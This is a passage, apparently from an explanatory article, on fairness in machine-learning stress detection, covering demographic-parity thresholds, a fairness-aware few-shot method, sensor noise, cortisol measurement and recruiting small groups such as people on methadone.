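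The researchers also set thresholds for demographic parity. Before the adjustment, the model classified 36% of women and 74% of men as pilots. This difference was largely correct, since 39% of the women and 76% of the men in the data were pilots. After the adjustment, the model classified 46% of women and 44% of men as pilots, which the paper reports as an 88% improvement in fairness. However, the model must have missed many male pilots.

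### Learning from a few examples

Few-shot learning trains a model to adapt to a new task from a handful of labelled examples. In *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*, Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025) applied it to recordings of faces and voices. During both training and adaptation, their method, FairM2S, penalises differences between women and men in sensitivity and false alarms.

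On the StressID dataset, FairM2S was 78.1% accurate, and its sensitivity differed by 0.062 between women and men. A standard few-shot method was 66.2% accurate, with a difference of 0.192. But 37 of the 53 people were counted as stressed, so always answering "stressed" would be 70% accurate, with no difference in sensitivity. Only nine of those 37 were women.

On a second dataset, of 128 students, the difference in sensitivity between women and men was unstable. It was 0.060 with one example of each answer, 0.429 with three and 0.012 with five, while accuracy stayed near 60%. Shelke and colleagues do not report sensitivity for each group, so a small difference could mean that the method detected more stress in the group with lower sensitivity or less in the other.

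### Better signals and more data

If stress barely changes one group's signal, the developer needs a clearer measurement. In the earlier example, cutting the standard deviation of women's readings from 5 beats to 3.3 would make their stress as easy to detect as men's is now. But a better sensor would also raise men's accuracy from 0.885 to 0.964, so a gap of about 0.08 would remain.

Averaging over a longer period is the easiest way to reduce noise. If successive readings were independent, the developer would need 2.25 times as much recording, or about 68 seconds instead of 30. But successive heartbeats are correlated, so the recording would probably have to be longer still, and a brief episode of stress might end before it was complete.

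Measuring more often does not always help. Ninh and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between skin conductance measured four times a second by a wristband and 700 times a second by a chest device. Since wrist readings often suffer from poor contact or movement, money may be better spent on straps that fit small wrists and lights that work on dark skin.

Adding a different kind of measurement may help more. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026), models that used only wearable signals misclassified half of the psychological stress episodes as rest. Adding salivary cortisol prevented many of these errors. But cortisol rises less in women than in men on average, especially in women on the pill, so adding it could improve detection more for men. An audit would have to test for this before developers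 treated cortisol measurement as a remedy.

As the earlier learning curve showed, more data help most when a group is small. A developer with a limited budget should therefore recruit from the smallest groups, including older adults and people who take medication, even if the final sample no longer matches the population.

The opioid experiment shows that a small amount of relevant data can help as much as a more complex method. Xiao and colleagues had only 14 sessions from people who had not yet taken their methadone. Ordinary training on about 11 of these sessions at a time gave a balanced accuracy of 0.745 on the rest, slightly better than the 0.718 from their invariance method trained on 32 healthy people. For people who had taken their dose, the invariance method scored higher, with 0.782 compared to 0.716 for ordinary training. Combining the two approaches gave the best results for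 both groups, 0.801 before the dose and 0.815 after it.
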